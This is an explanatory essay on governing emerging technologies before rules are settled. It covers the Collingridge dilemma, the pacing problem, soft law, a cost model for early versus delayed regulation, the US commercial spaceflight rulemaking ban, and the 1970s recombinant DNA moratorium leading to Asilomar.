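# Governing emerging technologies through expert convenings and stakeholder processes before rules are settled

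## What convenings do and why rules come late

A convening is a meeting or series of meetings held to produce advice, commitments or draft rules on a technology. Scientists, companies, academies and governments call them, usually when a technology is already in laboratories or on the market but no law deals with it specifically. The best known is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines for genetic engineering research. Later convenings have covered research on dangerous pathogens, synthetic DNA, nanomaterials, genome editing, geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate) and frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day).

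A stakeholder process is one in which the people a rule will affect (companies, researchers, civil society, the public, governments) help write it. Some convenings are stakeholder processes, but a committee of outside experts is not, because the rule won't affect its members.

Such meetings fill a gap that legislatures leave, often for years. Two ideas from the study of technology, which people often confuse, explain why the gap exists.

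### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, published *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) reconstructs his argument from two conditions for avoiding a technology's bad effects. People must know that the effects exist or are coming, and they must be able to change the technology to avoid them. These conditions tend to hold at different times. While a technology is young and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its social harms to justify restricting it. By the time the harms are plain, Collingridge wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). The early difficulty is now called the information problem, and the late one is called the power problem.

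Collingridge's own example was the motor car. In 1908, engineers and legislators could have changed its design or the terms of its use without much trouble, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Those effects are well known today, but changing the car is now slow and expensive.

The power problem has a technical side and a political one. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, explain the technical side, which Collingridge called entrenchment. As technologies spread, they come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. A different engine, for example, needs a different fuel and therefore different filling stations. On the political side, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes the constituencies that form around a technology and want it to continue. The benefits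 of an innovation are usually immediate and go to identifiable people, while its harms come later and are spread thinly across everyone. A parliament may therefore keep full legal authority to ban a technology but have no practical way to exercise that authority.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable. In the 1980 book, Collingridge advised preferring corrigible decisions, meaning ones where a mistake comes to light quickly and costs little to undo, and keeping several technical options open. Croy objected that flexibility costs money and that nobody can estimate how much of it is worth buying in a technology's early years, because that estimate needs the forecast that Collingridge ruled out. Croy thinks most technologies fall somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too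 late, and that prediction is possible to some degree.

The historical record seems to support Croy. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews four decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds that control worked well where a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, and where the risk came from research itself rather than from a product in wide use. It worked badly for newly discovered mechanisms of harm and for capabilities too diffuse to define well. The dilemma is therefore better read as a tendency whose strength varies by field. A meeting of specialists can weaken it early on, provided someone there already understands how the harm would occur.

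Liebert and Schmidt point out that the dilemma assumes a controller outside the technology, typically a government, that watches its development and then steers it. Researchers and engineers are inside it, and they can change the course of their own work before anyone outside has a strong enough case to compel them.

### The pacing problem

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described the pacing problem in 2011 as a widening gap between technical change and the legal and ethical oversight that lags behind it. Chatham House's *Can global technology governance anticipate the future?* (2021) quotes his description. Marchant's chapter *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* attributes the gap to legislative gridlock, rigid regulatory agencies and slow courts. According to the chapter, obsolete rules govern some problems as a result, and others have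 no meaningful oversight.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, explains the stiffness of agencies, which administrative lawyers call ossification. An American agency that wants to issue a rule must analyse its costs and benefits, often assess its environmental effects, satisfy reviewers elsewhere in the executive, take comments from the public and prepare for lawsuits. The agency's lawyers can veto parts of a draft that they think unlawful, and the drafters end up writing for litigation that they only imagine. By the time the rule takes effect, the practice it addressed may have gone. Many agencies respond by avoiding formal rules and issuing guidance documents instead, which Dickinson regards as a loss of transparency and accountability. (Dickinson also concludes that legislators should write fewer rules for particular technologies, which is one side of a long argument over when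 to act.)

Rules can be delayed further after lawmakers pass them. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) records that amendments in 2026 postponed the act's requirements for listed high-risk systems to December 2027, and those for AI inside certain regulated products to August 2028.

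Writers often treat the pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma as the same idea. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, presents pacing as another description of the timing issue in the dilemma. The motor car shows why the two are worth distinguishing. If someone in 1908 had reliably forecast the effects of leaded petrol, that would have solved the information problem, but a legislature would still have needed years to agree on a rule, and drivers would have bought a great many cars in the meantime. A legislature that could pass a rule in an afternoon would have had no pacing problem, but without a forecast it would not have known what the rule should require.

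Research and testing help when rules are late because knowledge is missing. If slow institutions are the cause, it helps to speed up their procedures or use instruments that bypass them. None of these remedies does much once a whole economy depends on the technology.

The problems do make each other worse. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) argues that the pacing problem compounds the dilemma, since slow institutions use up the period in which change is easy. The dilemma also worsens the pacing problem. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1* observes that regulators often wait on purpose, because many innovations fizzle out and a premature rule may regulate too much or too little. Some of the lag that people blame on slow procedure therefore comes from a lack of information, and faster rulemaking would not remove it.

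### Soft law

A statute is a law passed by a legislature. A regulation is a binding rule that an agency writes under powers granted by statute. The state can enforce both through fines, orders and courts. Soft law consists of instruments that create expectations about conduct but that the state cannot enforce in these ways. Examples in Marchant's *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) include private standards, professional guidelines, codes of conduct, statements of principle, certification programmes and partnerships between government and industry. A voluntary measure is a safety measure that an actor adopts without being legally required to.

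Marchant calls soft law a second-best solution that is often "the only game in town", and the case for it is mostly practical. It can be adopted and revised fairly quickly, and it can apply across borders. It can also address any concern that a technology raises, whereas an agency must stay within its legal mandate. Its faults come from the lack of enforcement. Responsible actors comply while others don't take part, vague wording makes compliance hard to measure, and a company can use a set of principles to appear to be acting. Soft law also reassures the public less than regulation does, and Marchant counts reassurance as an important secondary function of regulation.

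There is a great deal of soft law for AI. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites a survey of more than 600 soft-law programmes for AI and a separate dataset of more than 1,400 AI standards. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) searched official texts from twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the European Union, for provisions on assessing, testing, prohibiting and reporting on general-purpose AI. Only 22 per cent of the provisions they found were in binding law. They chose the jurisdictions for their range, so the figure is not a global estimate. They also excluded companies' voluntary pledges, and including them would make binding law's share even smaller.

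Soft law can easily become hard law. When a statute or regulation refers to a technical standard (incorporation by reference), the standard gains legal force that its writers could not give it. Definitions can also pass into law this way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the AI Act uses the definition of an AI system from a non-binding OECD recommendation. Insurers, research funders and journals can also make compliance with soft law a condition of cover, funding or publication.

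### Forms of convening

Seven forms recur, and they differ mainly in what they can issue.

A scientists' conference brings together specialists in a field, who often organize it themselves. It can issue a statement of principles, recommended precautions or a pledge about the participants' own work. In 2017, for example, AI researchers and others agreed on 23 principles at an Asilomar meeting held by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. Such a conference has no power over people who did not attend, and attendees who ignore what they agreed to risk little more than their reputations.

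An academy panel is a committee that a national academy of sciences or similar learned body appoints to review the evidence on a question, often at a government's request. The panel publishes its findings and recommendations in a report. Its influence comes from the standing of its members, and no ministry has to follow its recommendations.

A government that expects to make a continuing series of decisions may set up a standing advisory committee, which meets regularly to advise an agency on cases and guidelines as they come up. The committee can recommend approval, refusal or conditions, but an official decides. In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 limits such committees to giving advice unless a statute or presidential directive provides otherwise.

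An industry consortium can go further with its own members by writing a code of conduct, sharing best practices or drafting a technical standard, and it can make compliance a condition of membership. Its rules do not apply to competitors that decline to join, and it does not always move beyond general principles. The Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded and which later took in universities and charities, had published a set of general tenets by 2019, but Marchant thought it an open question whether detailed practices would follow.

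In multi-stakeholder drafting, a public authority or a standards body invites the affected groups to write the text together. The groups produce a draft rule, code or standard precise enough for an authority to adopt, but they cannot adopt it themselves. In 2018, a committee of the British House of Lords recommended this sequence for AI, starting with a cross-sector code that could later become the basis of a statute.

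A citizens' panel brings together lay people, often chosen by lottery, to question experts, deliberate and write down their conclusions. The OECD's *Emerging technology governance* (2023) describes a broader shift from technology assessment by experts alone to participatory forms. A panel can tell a government which uses and risks people accept once they have heard the evidence. It is poorly suited to settling technical disputes, and its conclusions are not binding.

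Governments can use a summit to issue a declaration, and companies can use it to make pledges. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* follows the AI summits from Bletchley in 2023 to New Delhi in 2026, which produced declarations and, at Seoul in 2024, voluntary safety commitments from developers. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes these commitments as pledges by self-selected participants. Governments can also stay out, as the United States and the United Kingdom did when they declined the Paris declaration in 2025, though more than eighty states and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration. States need a treaty to bind themselves, but *Soft law* (2017) argues that treaties demand too many resources to be effective for most technologies.

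None of these bodies can compel outsiders. For that reason, Marchant (2020), in *Governance of Emerging Technologies as a Wicked Problem*, argues for combining several imperfect tools so that each makes up for the others' flaws. In practice, organisers use the forms in sequence: a conference raises an alarm, an academy panel reviews it, and a drafting group turns the review into a text.

### The working parts

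A convening of any form that aims for a safety measure has to deal with up to seven matters: timing, participants, a pause, an agreed text, a test, compliance and revision.

Conveners have to decide when to meet, either while evidence of harm is thin or after the technology has begun to entrench itself. They also choose the participants, and so decide whose knowledge and interests are represented. The group may then want a moratorium, a temporary halt to a defined kind of work, either agreed among researchers or imposed by an authority. A moratorium gives researchers time to fill gaps in knowledge and lawmakers time to catch up. It needs a boundary, so that laboratories know which experiments stop and which continue, and a condition for ending.

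People who differ widely about the size of a risk can sign the same agreed text if its wording is vague enough. Testing requirements and thresholds make such disagreements harder to hide, because to write them the participants must say what they are afraid of in terms that a laboratory or a company can measure. A testing requirement is a rule that someone run a named test, and usually pass it, before work or release goes ahead, and a threshold is the measured level at which a stricter safety measure applies. The test results then add to what people know while the technology is still fairly easy to change.

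Compliance covers who follows the measure, who checks, and what happens to those who ignore it. Revision means a procedure, set in advance, for tightening, loosening or ending the measure, which is close to what Collingridge meant by a corrigible decision. These parts depend on one another. A moratorium with no test attached has no agreed way to end, and a test that nobody can revise becomes outdated as the technology changes, leaving a voluntary measure with the fault people find in statutes.

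## When to write a rule: acting early against waiting

A government that suspects a new technology is dangerous can write a rule now, with little evidence, or wait until it knows more. An early rule may restrict harmless work, and waiting may let a harmful technology become entrenched. People who agree on how likely the danger is can still disagree about when to act, because they may disagree about which mistake would be harder to undo.

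### Option value

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher in the United States and Claude Henry in France separately analysed irreversible choices, such as whether to develop a stretch of wild land. An owner who waits a year can still build, but building destroys the wilderness for good. If the owner will learn more about what the wilderness is worth during that year, waiting has an extra value, called option value, because the owner can then decide with better information. Someone who compares only the average costs and benefits of building will overlook this value and build too readily. Option value exists only if new information is coming and the owner can still act on it.

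People usually apply this argument to harm. An escaped organism may be impossible to recall, so there is option value in not releasing it yet. But rules can be hard to reverse too. Firms that have paid to comply with a rule may want to keep it because it burdens new competitors, and governments seldom revisit old rules. The American policy analyst Adam Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, cites a 2017 Deloitte survey which found that 68 per cent of US federal regulations had never changed and 17 per cent had changed only once. Many of those rules may have needed no change, so the survey doesn't measure how many bad ones survive. But European politicians were already fighting over revisions to the AI Act in early 2026, and The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) treats this as normal, with some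 rules enduring and others changing with the political climate.

### A worked example

Suppose there are two periods of a few years each, and everyone learns at the start of the second whether a suspected hazard is real. The hazard is real with probability p. A rule costs c = 10 in each period and removes the harm completely. Without a rule, a real hazard causes harm of L = 100 in each period.

Two more probabilities describe how hard it is to undo a mistake. The first, s (for "sticky"), is the probability that the government cannot repeal a rule that turns out to be unnecessary. The second, e (for "entrenched"), is the probability that the government, having waited, can no longer adopt a rule that turns out to be necessary.

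Acting now costs c in the first period whatever the truth is. In the second period the rule costs c again if the hazard is real, and also if the hazard is not real but the rule has stuck. The expected total is

c + pc + (1−p)sc.

Waiting costs nothing if the hazard is not real. If it is real, society bears L in the first period. In the second it pays c if it can still adopt the rule and L if it can't. The expected total is

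pL + p[(1−e)c + eL].

The two totals are equal when

p = c(1+s) / [L + e(L−c) + sc].

Acting now is cheaper above this break-even probability, and waiting is cheaper below it. The table gives the break-even for four extreme cases, along with the total costs of acting now and of waiting for a hazard that has a 15 per cent chance of being real.

| Case | Break-even probability | Cost of acting now if p = 15% | Cost of waiting if p = 15% |
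|---|---|---|---|
| Both mistakes reversible (s = 0, e = 0) | 10% | 11.5 | 16.5 |
| Unneeded rule permanent (s = 1, e = 0) | about 18% | 20 | 16.5 |
| Needed rule impossible later (s = 0, e = 1) | about 5% | 11.5 | 30 |
| Neither mistake reversible (s = 1, e = 1) | 10% | 20 | 30 |

If both mistakes are reversible, the second period costs the same whatever the government did in the first. The choice is then between paying 10 for certain and risking 100, so the break-even is 10 per cent. The break-even is also 10 per cent if neither mistake is reversible, because the government is then choosing for both periods at once. More generally, it equals c/L whenever s and e are equal. Irreversibility favours waiting only if the rule is harder to undo than the technology, and acting only if the reverse is true.

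The size of the harm matters more than either. If the harm, L, is 10,000 instead of 100, the break-even probability ranges from about 0.05 per cent to 0.2 per cent. At that scale, the argument is mostly about whether anyone can tell a one-in-a-hundred hazard from a one-in-a-million hazard.

### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that people will know by the second period whether the work is dangerous, whatever the government does. Often they can learn this only by doing the work. Suppose a rule stops the work, so nobody learns anything in the first period, and both mistakes are otherwise reversible. A government that initially thought the hazard 15 per cent likely will still think so in the second period, and will keep the rule. Acting now therefore costs 20, while waiting costs 16.5. The break-even probability rises from 10 per cent to about 18 per cent, the same as if the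 rule could not be repealed.

A rule that lets work continue under safeguards avoids much of this problem. Biologists working with recombinant DNA in the 1970s did their experiments under containment, and the experience they gained helped to loosen the rules later. A rule that requires tests can also produce information that nobody would otherwise have collected.

Waiting doesn't guarantee that regulators will learn more. Some harms take decades to appear, and companies may keep the relevant data to themselves. Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, recalls a 1993 argument about fisheries by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters. When nobody knows how much fishing a stock can bear, political pressure favours the optimistic estimate, and the fleet overfishes despite laws meant to prevent it. The same thing can happen with a technology once people's incomes depend on how risky it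 is judged to be.

The example also assumes that a rule immediately removes all harm, but companies may find ways around a rule or campaign against it. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) calls the resulting dangers reactive risks, and recommends planning to cope with some harm as well as trying to prevent it. The totals also don't show who bears the losses. A loss of 100 to passengers who accepted a risk is different from the same loss to strangers.

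### Precaution

Much of the dispute over timing comes from different guesses about s, e and L. People who favour precaution think e is high or L is enormous. Kolt (2024) argues in the Washington University Law Review that lawmakers should anticipate improbable catastrophes from AI as well as the harms already visible, and cites COVID-19 as an example of the harm that overlooking such events can do.

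Parson makes a more general argument by reworking Collingridge's dilemma. Collingridge tied knowledge to a late stage and control to an early one, but Parson treats them as separate conditions, each of which can be strong or weak at any stage. Civil aviation and nuclear power are cases of weak knowledge and strong control. Engineers could not calculate every path to a disaster, so they built several layers of protection into equipment, procedures and training. Competent organisations ran the few facilities, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety in principle. Parson counts both as successes, while allowing that they may be more cautious than necessary.

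A capability is much harder to control once it has spread. Parson gives the example of gene-editing kits, which were already on sale to hobbyists for about $200. When thousands of people are using a technology at home, a government can either intervene earlier, at the research stage, or hope for the best. Parson would therefore accept some excessive control at the start, provided regulators can tighten or loosen it as they learn.

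Critics reply that precaution can justify stopping almost anything, because anyone can imagine a catastrophe with a large enough L. On the blog Technology Liberation Front, Thierer describes the precautionary principle as a demand that developers prove their inventions harmless, and complains that people who want early control rarely explain what that control would involve. Parson answers that assessors should consider harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, but should have to explain how each harm could come about and state their uncertainty, preferably in numbers.

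That would help, though it can't remove the difficulty with very rare events. Physicists reviewed fears that particle colliders could destroy the Earth, judged the risk small enough, and went ahead, and nothing happened. Parson admits that we would see the same result whether the assessment was sound or was a ritual followed by good luck.

### Permissionless innovation

Thierer holds nearly the opposite view, known as permissionless innovation. He argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default and that governments should deal with problems as they appear. His argument depends on a high s and on the value of learning by doing. Early rules are guesses, they tend to stay in place, and nobody sees the inventions they prevent. Some existing law also always applies to a new product. Thierer lists product liability suits, recalls and action against unfair or deceptive practices,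 all of which respond to harm that has already occurred.

One objection to relying on lawsuits is that they come after the injury. Compensation works poorly if the harm is permanent, if nobody can trace it to one company, or if it exceeds what the company owns. Thierer concedes that precaution is most justifiable for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic" or directly threaten life and limb, and that some technologies may even warrant prohibition. Thierer also wants Congress to have more expertise so that it can identify the dangers that need immediate attention.

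This narrows the gap between Thierer and Parson considerably, but it leaves open how to treat a technology before anyone knows whether it belongs on the list of exceptions. Several of Thierer's criteria fit sudden, visible dangers better than the delayed, diffuse harms that Parson considers typical of innovation, so a default of permission will tend to miss those harms until the technology is in wide use. Parson's own history is somewhat reassuring here, because countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and then gradually cleaned them up. But correcting harms later works only if nothing irreversible happens in the meantime.

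### Soft law first

Marchant points out that a statute may never come. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant recalls discussions about nanotechnology fifteen years earlier in which some participants insisted that only binding law would do. The United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology when Marchant wrote. A guideline or standard can take effect now, and it is easier to abandon than a statute if it proves mistaken.

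The main weakness of soft law is compliance. Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez compiled 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure that their commitments were met. Marchant acknowledges that AI companies have less reason to comply than many others, because following some guidelines would mean giving up profitable practices.

Marchant replies that soft law can be enforced. Leading journals will not publish stem cell research unless the researchers show that they followed agreed standards, and few scientists can ignore that requirement. Companies also follow voluntary standards to keep governments from imposing something stricter. Both mechanisms depend on an outside body, either a journal that can refuse to publish or a government that can regulate. Where neither exists, binding rules may never follow the soft law, and the technology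 may become entrenched while everyone points to the voluntary code.

### Planned adaptive regulation

Jonathan Wiener, an American law professor, is among the best-known advocates of a different approach, planned adaptive regulation. The government adopts a rule early and decides at the same time when to review it and what evidence to collect for the review. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends this as the default for emerging technologies because information about them is scarce at first and they keep changing. The paper treats extreme risks separately because a government cannot learn from a catastrophe and adjust. For these risks, it recommends specifying the possible disasters and working through scenarios in advance.

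The approach is close to Collingridge's remedy of corrigible decisions, which he meant to apply to technologies as well as rules. For example, a power system made up of many small plants is easier to change than one that depends on a few huge ones. Corrigible decisions lower both s and e, and good monitoring shortens the period of ignorance. In the worked example, a government that reduced s and e to zero could ignore irreversibility and compare the cost of the rule with the harm it expected in the next few years. Collingridge's advice was more modest than Thierer's reading of the dilemma as an implicit case for controlling technologies before they spread.

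Planned revision has drawbacks. Companies dislike investing under a rule that may change, every review gives lobbyists another chance to influence the rule, and a busy agency may never carry out the review. Adaptive rules also leave more decisions to technical officials. Parson, who favours adaptive rules, accepts that this takes some power away from elected bodies and raises problems of accountability. Writing the review date and the evidence to be considered into the law can reduce some of these problems if the law specifies them well, because companies then know what to expect and officials have less room to delay the review.

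### Sunset clauses, triggers and bans on early rules

A sunset clause ends a law on a stated date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters must therefore win a vote to keep the rule, whereas normally opponents must win one to repeal it. This makes an unneeded rule less likely to survive, although some legislatures will renew out of habit. A needed rule may lapse because the legislature is deadlocked. Lawmakers also have to guess at the date, since they choose it before they know when the evidence will arrive.

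An if-then trigger ties a rule to an event or a measurement instead of a date. For example, a legislature might decide that licensing begins once a product reaches a certain number of users, or that a ban begins after a certain kind of accident. The legislature can decide this before an industry has grown strong enough to resist, which lowers e. The law has to state what counts as the event, who decides that it has happened, and whether the rule then follows automatically. If the event is an accident, somebody has to be hurt, or nearly hurt, before anything changes.

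A legislature that worries mainly about premature rules can forbid an agency to write them before a certain date. This gives an industry time to experiment, but if the hazard proves real, the agency can't respond until the ban ends or an exception applies.

### The spaceflight learning period

The United States has had such a ban for commercial human spaceflight since 2004. The Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authority over the safety of people aboard private spacecraft, but barred it from using most of that authority for eight years. Flights can go ahead during this pause in rulemaking, which official documents call a moratorium or a "learning period".

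Despite the ban, the FAA still licenses launches to protect people on the ground and sets requirements for crew training and qualifications. Companies must warn passengers in writing about the risks and tell them that the government has not certified the vehicle. Most of the people who go without protection have therefore agreed to do so, which makes waiting easier to defend here than for a technology that endangers bystanders.

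The safety record of commercial human spaceflight is too short to support many firm conclusions. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* counts 51 licensed or permitted missions with people aboard by May 2025. One of the 36 suborbital flights ended in disaster, a 2014 test of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo that killed one crew member and injured another. None of the 15 orbital flights did, but that may be partly because NASA, an important customer for orbital flights, sets its own safety standards, including an estimated chance of losing the crew of no more than 1 in 270.

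The ban was planned to last eight years and expire in 2012, but Congress has repeatedly extended it. Later expiry dates included October 2023, March 2024 and January 2025. In December 2024 Congress moved the date to January 1, 2028, by which time the ban would have lasted about twenty-three years. That date still stood when the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* was updated in November 2026.

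The ban also has an accident trigger, which allows but does not require the FAA to regulate a design feature or operating practice that has caused a serious or fatal injury, or that contributed to an event with a high risk of one. The 2014 crash met this condition, but the FAA wrote no new rule, and the accident investigators did not recommend one.

Congress hoped that industry standards would develop in the meantime, and in 2015 it told the FAA to help. ASTM International, a standards body, formed a commercial spaceflight committee the following year. According to GAO's *Commercial Space Transportation* (2024), an audit for Congress, the committee had published only one new standard specific to the safety of people on board before October 2023. It covered failure tolerance, a suborbital vehicle's ability to stay safe when a component fails. Three more followed that October and November,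 on the medical fitness of suborbital passengers, the design of crewed suborbital vehicles and survival aboard orbital vehicles. In November 2024, ASTM International (2024) was still drafting a standard for design features common to different types of vehicle.

The FAA counted 35 other published standards from 2019 to 2021 that can apply to human spaceflight but are not specific to it. But its industry advisory committee judged that companies made minimal use of published standards, and the FAA did not collect figures on their use.

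The ban seems to have slowed learning inside the regulator. FAA officials told GAO that they prioritised work for which they had legal authority, and that they could not hire staff to regulate passenger safety while the law forbade such regulation. Three companies said the agency contributed little to the meetings where engineers drafted the standards. The companies did learn from their flights, but treated much of what they learned as proprietary. For that reason, Ligor, Miller and colleagues (2023) could not directly assess individual companies' safety practices when they reviewed the industry for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in *Assessing the Readiness for Human Commercial Spaceflight Safety Regulations*. The researchers recommended letting the ban expire and giving the FAA more money and staff.

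The industry disagrees. A senior SpaceX executive argued that early rules could "risk freezing the industry at an early stage" and hold back technology that would make flights safer. The FAA's advisory committee thought the industry would be ready for rules only when flights were routine and frequent, which it said could take decades. In April 2025, a second committee of industry representatives and specialists found no urgent need for a new safety framework. It also argued that the slow pace of standards development was appropriate because the industry had barely grown.

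It is hard to say who is right, because nobody has defined readiness. In 2017 the FAA produced a list of indicators, such as the size of the industry and its progress on standards. Ligor and colleagues found that many of these indicators were poorly defined or could not be measured, and that the people they interviewed struggled to name a clear point at which the ban should end. Because there is no agreed test for ending the ban, each extension has been a political decision, and the operators have had a stake in the outcome.

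The FAA told Congress in 2023 that both it and the industry were ready for a new framework, and that it would begin developing rules when the ban expired. It had estimated that a final rule would take about five years from the start of consultation. Some of that consultation has taken place, but if the ban lapses in January 2028, passengers will probably still lack a full set of safety rules for several more years. A serious accident could bring rules sooner, but the Congressional Research Service notes that some in the field would rather have rules developed methodically than written in a hurry after a crash.

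## How recombinant DNA research got its containment levels, 1973–1976

The American spaceflight industry still has no agreed test for ending its pause in rulemaking. Molecular biologists also had to decide how to end a pause, after a group of them asked colleagues everywhere in July 1974 to stop certain experiments. They agreed on conditions for resuming about seven months later. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued detailed rules based on those conditions. The biologists admitted throughout that they could not measure the risk, so they had to base the rules on other, measurable things.

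### The technique and the fear

Recombinant DNA combines pieces of DNA from different sources, often different species. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) describes the basic experiment. Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, alongside their chromosome. A researcher extracts a plasmid and cuts it open with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA at particular points. The researcher then cuts up DNA from another species, such as a frog, and mixes the two. Some of the plasmids close again with a piece of frog DNA inside, and the researcher puts these back into bacteria. Whenever a bacterium divides, both daughter cells receive a copy of the frog DNA, so a flask of bacteria soon contains billions of copies. Biologists call this cloning. The plasmid is the vector, which carries the foreign DNA, and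 the bacterium is the host. A virus that infects bacteria (a bacteriophage, or phage) can also be a vector.

The usual host for recombinant DNA was *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and to put the hybrid into *E. coli*. Berg's student Janet Mertz described the idea at a workshop, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg to object. The fear was that a bacterium carrying tumour-virus genes might infect a laboratory worker, multiply in the gut and spread to other people, or pass the genes to other bacteria. Nobody knew how likely any of these steps was. Berg consulted other scientists and that autumn postponed the part of the experiment that involved *E. coli*.

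*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991) gives a detailed history of what followed. Donald Fredrickson was the NIH director who issued the 1976 rules, so he was also judging his own work. Some evidence about SV40 was reassuring. Early polio vaccines had contained it by accident, and by 1973 nobody had found a change in cancer rates among the millions of people who received them. But many molecular biologists had little training in handling germs, worked with viruses on open benches, and sucked cultures into glass pipettes by mouth, with a cotton plug to keep the liquid out.

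Until 1972, joining DNA from different species was laborious. That year Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated a restriction enzyme, EcoRI, and researchers found that it left "sticky" ends that could attach to any DNA cut with the same enzyme. The discovery allowed far more laboratories to do the kind of experiment that Berg had postponed.

### The letters of 1973 and 1974

In June 1973 Boyer spoke at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, an informal annual meeting in New Hampshire. He and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had used EcoRI to join two plasmids, each with a gene for resistance to a different antibiotic, and had put the result into *E. coli*. With only half a day of the meeting left, two researchers in the audience, Ed Ziff and Paul Sedat, asked the conference chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to schedule a discussion of the hazards. After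 about half an hour's discussion on the last morning, those still present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences and the Institute of Medicine to set up a committee. They also voted to publish the request.

Singer and Söll's letter appeared in *Science* that September. They mentioned the technique's likely benefits and warned that it could create hybrid plasmids and viruses with unpredictable effects, and that some of these hybrids might endanger laboratory workers and the public. They proposed no restrictions, but asked the committee to recommend actions or guidelines if it thought them necessary.

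The academy asked Berg to lead the committee. He met six colleagues for one day at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 17 April 1974. By then other scientists were asking for plasmids to do tumour-virus experiments like the one he had given up. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled in Time's *Doomsday*. He also remembered Norton Zinder, one of the six, saying that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do such experiments. By the end of the day they had agreed on a pause and an international conference.

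They published their letter in July with eleven signatures, including those of Boyer and Cohen. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two classes of experiment:

- Type 1 covered new plasmids that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, if those bacteria did not already have it. It also covered plasmids with new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics.
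- Type 2 covered joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA that can copy itself.

The signatories asked researchers to weigh carefully any plan to put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, because many animal cells contain DNA sequences also found in tumour viruses, but they did not ask anyone to stop such work. They asked the NIH director to consider setting up an advisory committee to oversee experiments on the hazards, develop ways to limit the spread of recombinant molecules and write guidelines. They also called for an international meeting early in 1975. They acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that worthwhile research would suffer.

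The pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to contain them. That was vague, but the planned meeting meant someone would soon have to decide. The pause was also narrow, partly because, according to Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, its proposers thought others would accept a shorter list of experiments more readily.

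No one had the power to enforce the pause. Some scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as universally observed. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, complained that the call for a pause, as printed in *Nature*, omitted a word and seemed to ban his long-standing research. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama stopped Type 1 experiments already under way and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions.

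### The Asilomar conference

The organisers planned to end the meeting with a single written statement. They appointed three working groups to draft recommendations: one on plasmids and phages, one on animal viruses, and one on DNA from eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including animals and plants). The groups would present their drafts for the participants to debate, and the organisers would then write the statement in time for the last morning.

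About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Some 90 were American and the rest came from twelve other countries. Berg made the final choice of whom to invite. Nearly all were molecular biologists, and the exclusion of other views drew complaints before the meeting ended. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until it was over. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened by explaining that the discussion would give more weight to hazards than to benefits. He also told the scientists that they had no one else to turn to if they failed to agree.

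The participants spent most of the first day on technical talks. On Tuesday the plasmid group presented a long classification of experiments and precautions. Anderson asked which of its members had experience with organisms that could cause epidemics, and they admitted that they had too little. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to lift the moratorium without adopting the group's categories. Singer asked him what had changed in six months.

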